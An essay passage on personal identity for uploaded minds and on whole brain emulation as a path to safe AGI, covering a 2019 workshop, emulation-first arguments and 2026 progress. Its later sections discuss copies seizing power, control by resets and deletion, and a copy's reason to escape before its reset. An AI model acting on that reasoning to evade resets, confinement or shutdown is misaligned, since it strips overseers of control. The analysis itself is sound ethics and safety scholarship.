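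A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, raises the objection that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. One mind might have a stronger claim than any human has, or many minds might have ordinary claims that add up. Diverged copies of a human plainly fit the second description. On Wiley's count, a thousand of them are a thousand people, each with a normal person's needs, so a limit on copying would have to rest on their number, not on what any one of them needs.

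### When someone may end a copy

Someone who wakes in the old body after a nondestructive upload may be disappointed. Wiley treats this as a practical problem, which anyone who minds can avoid by choosing a destructive procedure. Others may be glad to have one branch live as an upload while the other carries on as before. He calls it "a matter for the lawyers, not the philosophers" if a malicious operator or a faulty machine leaves the original alive against the patient's wishes.

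Wiley's premises imply that the clinic may not now kill the person in the old body. That person has had thoughts since the scan that the upload does not remember, so they are two people. Nobody else will look back on those thoughts as their own. Killing the person in the old body would therefore end a person, and the upload's survival would not make up for it, any more than one sister's survival makes up for the other's death.

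The clinic might point to the consent form. The person in the old body signed it, on Wiley's view, and remembers doing so. But patients can ordinarily withdraw consent until a procedure is over, and somebody pleading to be let out of the building has withdrawn it. The upload can't insist on the original terms either, because an equal claim to the past doesn't give either of them authority over the other's life.

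The morality of destructive uploading depends on timing, and more strictly than Wiley's advice suggests. If technicians stop the brain, scan it and never restart it, there is no separate branch to kill. If they scan a conscious patient at noon and destroy the brain at ten past, the person who lived those ten minutes has no successor. This is true even if the upload is still a file on a disk, because the patient has been forming new memories since the scan. For the same reason, a stored backup preserves a person only as they were when it was made.

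Ten minutes between the scan and the death may seem too short for the procedure to count as a killing. Sedatives can erase the memory of a longer period in which the patient was awake and talking, and nobody treats that as a death. Cerullo's criterion requires only half of the earlier psychological structure. Without an added requirement about causal history, it supports the same conclusion, because the upload has nearly all the structure of the person who dies at 12:10. Wiley could use this to argue that when a brief branch ends, a person loses memories but does not die. But then awake copies would not become six persons within a fraction of a second, and the trolley case would have to weigh five against something closer to one. He cannot count copies as separate persons almost immediately in the trolley case but only after a longer time in the clinic.

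The conflict would matter most if people used copies for labour. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds often and replace them with more productive ones on the same hardware, which could give enormous numbers of adult minds very short lives. Wiley raised the possibility that digital workers might be slaves in his 2014 essay about a science-fiction film, *'Interstellar' Might Depict AI Slavery*, which responded to a Slate article. His account of copying makes the charge more serious for uploads. On the quick count, an employer who starts a hundred copies of a willing worker at nine and deletes them at five has killed a hundred people, and an operator who resets an emulation as a safety measure has also killed someone. The worker's agreement that morning does not settle the matter, because by the afternoon each copy has its own reasons to want to keep living.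 Merging the copies into one person each evening, as in Wiley's novel, would at least preserve their memories, provided that they still wanted to merge.

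## Brain emulation as a route to advanced AI

Some researchers have seen copying and resetting minds as tools for making advanced AI safer. They hope that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, would be less dangerous if it began as a copy of a human mind. Others expect emulation research to bring dangerous AI sooner. Carboncopies held a workshop on this dispute in March 2019. Wiley sat on the panel and summarized the speakers' positions in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019).

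### The 2019 workshop

Koene opened with the fear that an AI might pass some threshold and then improve itself too fast for anyone to understand or control. Emulation might let people keep pace with it. But it might also allow one malicious upload to dominate everyone else, or let AI developers learn something about intelligence they would never otherwise have discovered.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped found two organisations concerned with existential risk, doubted that emulation would let people keep up, and compared it to helping horses compete with cars. He also thought emulations might start a runaway of their own. If an emulation could become more capable by giving up part of its humanity, the most powerful ones might no longer be quite human. This partly answers a complaint in *Whole Brain Emulation and AI Safety*, Carboncopies' programme for the event, that people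 who warn of runaway emulations rarely explain how a runaway would happen.

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Koene concluded that emulation research would not necessarily help AI developers much. Wiley suggests this is because engineers might reproduce the low-level behaviour of neurons without learning what algorithms they carry out. Sandberg's worst case was an AI that works well until it suddenly becomes dangerous, so he wanted the dangers to appear early, while people could still manage them.

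Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, called emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and preferred to engineer it directly. He worried more about existing AI, which he said was used mostly for selling, spying and killing, and he wanted humanity as a whole to govern it.

Wiley disagreed with Goertzel about democratic control of AI. He wrote that crowds easily become mobs and that minorities might suffer badly if AI followed the wishes of one or two dominant populations. He did not propose a better arrangement. On emulation, Wiley concluded that "although the risks are real, so are the benefits", which does not settle whether anyone should try to build it before other kinds of AI.

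Wiley's later writing on AI does not settle the matter either. His *Automated Workforce Scenarios*, from May 2026, considers what people will do when machines can do every job. He recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil this in 2001 and getting no real answer. He would prefer a world in which everyone lives on dividends from automated companies, and he cannot see why firms dismiss staff instead of letting each employee produce a hundred times as much. The argument does not involve personal identity. The AIs in it are tools, and the only hint of uploading is a joke about spending "postbiological eternity" painting.

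In 2015 Wiley also published a counterargument to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help to create it. Identity could matter here, because in many versions the superintelligence punishes a simulated copy of the person. On the branching view, you could not dismiss that copy's suffering as a stranger's. This is an inference from Wiley's premises, and it makes the threat more troubling but no more likely.

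### Why some people wanted emulation first

Anna Salamon made the case for emulation in a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. People who design an AI from scratch have to give it acceptable goals, and most possible goals would be disastrous in a very powerful system. An accurate emulation of a particular person would already have that person's values.

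Salamon did not expect a world of emulations to last. Emulated researchers could design other forms of AGI faster than biological researchers. A clan of copies might seize power, or competition might gradually eliminate the human traits that made emulations attractive. Salamon still argued that passing through this unstable period would probably improve the odds of a good outcome.

Much of the expected benefit came from speed. If a country's emulations thought a thousand times faster than people, a four-year lead over its rivals would give them four thousand years of thinking time to work on safety. Salamon says the United States had a four-year lead with the atomic bomb. Computers would also seem slower to the emulations, which would make it easier to keep track of experimental AI programs.

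Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared this route with two others, designing AGI from scratch and borrowing some principles from the brain without copying a particular person's. Eth argued that safety follows a J-shaped curve as AI becomes more like a human brain. Safety falls at first, because brain-like systems are messy and hard to align with chosen values. It rises only when the system is close enough to a real person to have compassion and other human values, and a faithful emulation would be safer than an AI designed from scratch.

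Eth took the first part of this argument from Bostrom, who nevertheless leaned towards designing AI from scratch. Bostrom reasoned that designed AI would eventually overtake emulations, so building emulations first would mean two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replied that the second would be much safer if fast, intelligent and carefully chosen uploads managed it. However, if companies rather than the public chose whom to upload, they might favor profitable people over ethical ones, and competition might lead them to skip safeguards.

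The plan requires the emulation to keep a trustworthy person's character, whether or not that person survives. A same-body theorist could think the volunteer died in the scanner and still trust the duplicate to do safety research. Wiley's answer to the survival question would therefore affect who volunteers for a destructive scan more than whether the emulation is safe.

### The danger of getting only part of the way

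Salamon recognized that the same three inputs (computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) would also speed up brain-like AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* bases its main objection on this overlap. It accepts that a true human emulation could be very valuable, but argues that any project able to build one would have produced dangerous capabilities earlier. A faithful emulation needs nearly every part of the mind to work properly, whereas an AI company might profit from understanding just one part, such as how the brain learns. If the project then stalled, the company would have a better learning algorithm even though no trustworthy emulation existed.

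Machine learning could make this worse. Researchers who cannot work out what some part of the brain does might train an artificial substitute until the whole system performs well. The substitute would make the system more capable but not necessarily more human, so it would weaken the main reason for trusting it.

A commenter who supports mapping the brain's wiring replied that some projects could help safety much more than they help AI development. The commenter thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI developers would like to have. Innate drives such as loneliness and compassion depend on a few thousand other groups of neurons, which developers do not need to understand to build AGI. Specialists characterize about ten of these groups a year, so three thousand would take three centuries. A wiring map could show specialists which groups to study first.

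The author answered that the objection was not mainly about projects that only map wiring. But people have often promised a lot of safety in return for a little acceleration, with bad results, and the author doubts that funders can identify the exceptions. That record is a good reason for suspicion, but the commenter's distinction is still more useful to a funder than judging all emulation research as one category. Studying the circuits behind compassion carries different risks from studying how the cortex learns, even if both contribute to emulation.

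The commenter also rejected the idea that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it. The commenter said that even the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time by simulating each transistor. If the same is true of brains, engineers will have to understand and simplify what they copy, which would weaken Wiley's reason for expecting brain emulation to be of little help to AI.

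### Brain emulation in 2026

The most advanced work is on fruit flies. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has roughly fifty million connections but no rules for changing them, so the simulated fly cannot form a memory. In September Google and the Janelia research campus announced a map of about 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and central nervous system. Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe the map in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*.

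Human-scale simulations are much less faithful. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons at Fudan University in China. It ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real speed, so the roughly five minutes of brain activity it covered would have taken ten hours to compute. The researchers gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, and the simulation was not an upload of that person.

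*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out. The difference matters for safety because an imitation of a trustworthy person may behave quite differently from that person in situations the training data did not cover.

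The same question applies to a Stanford project reported in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Its scientists plan to collect data for five years and use it to train a model of the human brain. Such a model could predict brain activity well without working as a brain does.

Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has captured every spike from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on fish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

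| Species | Neurons | Furthest work so far | Schons's optimistic estimate for a convincing emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole-brain model driving a simulated body, without memory | three to eight years, about $100 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | models of single regions, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex | 2030s, about $1 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | simplified simulation with estimated wiring | late 2040s, tens of billions of dollars |

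Schons thinks the costs could easily be ten times higher and the date for human emulation could slip by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. This is a serious problem for the emulation-first plan, because nobody could choose an ethical volunteer and expect the emulation to have that person's character. Eth placed a generic human brain between brain-inspired AI and the emulation of a particular person, so it may also fall in the dangerous part of the J-curve.

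### What remains of the emulation-first plan

Developers built today's most capable AI without emulating a brain, and it is improving much faster than emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that even if AGI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would take at least six more months, and more realistically over a year. Laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before researchers can experiment on them, and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain.

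The emulation would then need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and run at no more than about five times human speed. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would provide twenty years of thinking time instead of four thousand. At the central estimate of $40,000 an hour, running one emulation continuously would cost about $350 million a year. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

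To trust an emulation, we would also need a good model of how its neurons change over days and months. Drugs and small genetic differences can alter a person's personality and judgement, so modest errors in this model might produce someone who is effectively drunk or insane. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn and would be of little use for a long research project.

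These estimates are rough, but they would have to be very wrong for emulation to be a realistic way of getting ahead of AI. Schons, who took up the subject hoping to reduce the risks from AI, has also become less confident in that motive because AI is developing so quickly. Medical uses and insight into human motives are now better reasons to fund brain mapping than the race to build the first AGI.

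The same facts weaken the claim that emulation research is dangerous. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on it would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes so little to current AI.

A long international pause in AI development could revive both arguments. It might give emulation time to catch up, and according to the 2026 assessment, emulation has little value otherwise. But a pause would also make a newly discovered brain algorithm more valuable to anyone trying to evade the restrictions. Governments that wanted to use a pause to develop emulation would therefore have to control the neuroscience as well as the AI companies.

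### Safety through deletion

Some proposals for keeping emulations safe depend on deleting them. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. An operator saves an emulation at its most productive, makes a fresh copy for each short task and deletes that copy afterwards.

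This procedure could also keep a workforce loyal. The operator would test one saved mind exhaustively, then staff a police force or an inspection team with its copies. The copies would agree to be deleted before experience could change their values. Two rival states could use mixed teams to enforce a treaty, since regular resets would stop the inspectors from carrying military secrets home. Shulman thought this might prevent ruinous competition, but warned that it could also support a permanent totalitarian state.

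A copy's willingness to be deleted may depend on its view of identity. Shulman, citing Parfit, notes that someone who emphasizes psychological similarity might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out. Wiley's rule for counting copies implies that each deletion ends a person, though Wiley does not make this claim about superorganisms.

The copies' consent would make this more like self-sacrifice than murder, and Shulman points out that a soldier might accept death many times over for a cause. But the operator could experiment on thousands of copies to find the training that makes them most willing to die. Consent produced this way is poor evidence that the arrangement is acceptable. It also may not last, because a copy that came to share Wiley's view would have a strong reason to escape before its reset. An operator who relied on deletion for safety would need to know what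 the copies believed about personal identity, and would have an incentive to stop them from changing their minds.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, show that the conflict extends well beyond deletion. They imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma from the scans of thousands of volunteers, after governments ban more advanced versions of conventional AI. To align Emma with human values, the company uses familiar safety techniques such as confinement, surveillance and changes to her goals. If Emma is conscious, or there is a real chance that she is, these techniques may wrong her much as they would wrong a human prisoner.

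Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems. They do not say that ethical alignment is impossible, or that anyone should release the systems unaligned. Their argument does not require Wiley's theory, because deceiving or hurting Emma could be wrong whoever she was before. It also applies to future conventional AI, if such systems merit moral consideration.

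The problem may arise with animals first. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint prompted by the Eon Systems fly, says mouse and human brains are the declared next targets and argues that researchers can now start to measure suffering in emulations. The fly's behaviour does not show that it feels anything, but it would be harder to dismiss the possibility that a faithful mouse emulation does. Before running thousands of copies of one, a laboratory should decide what evidence of distress would make it stop.
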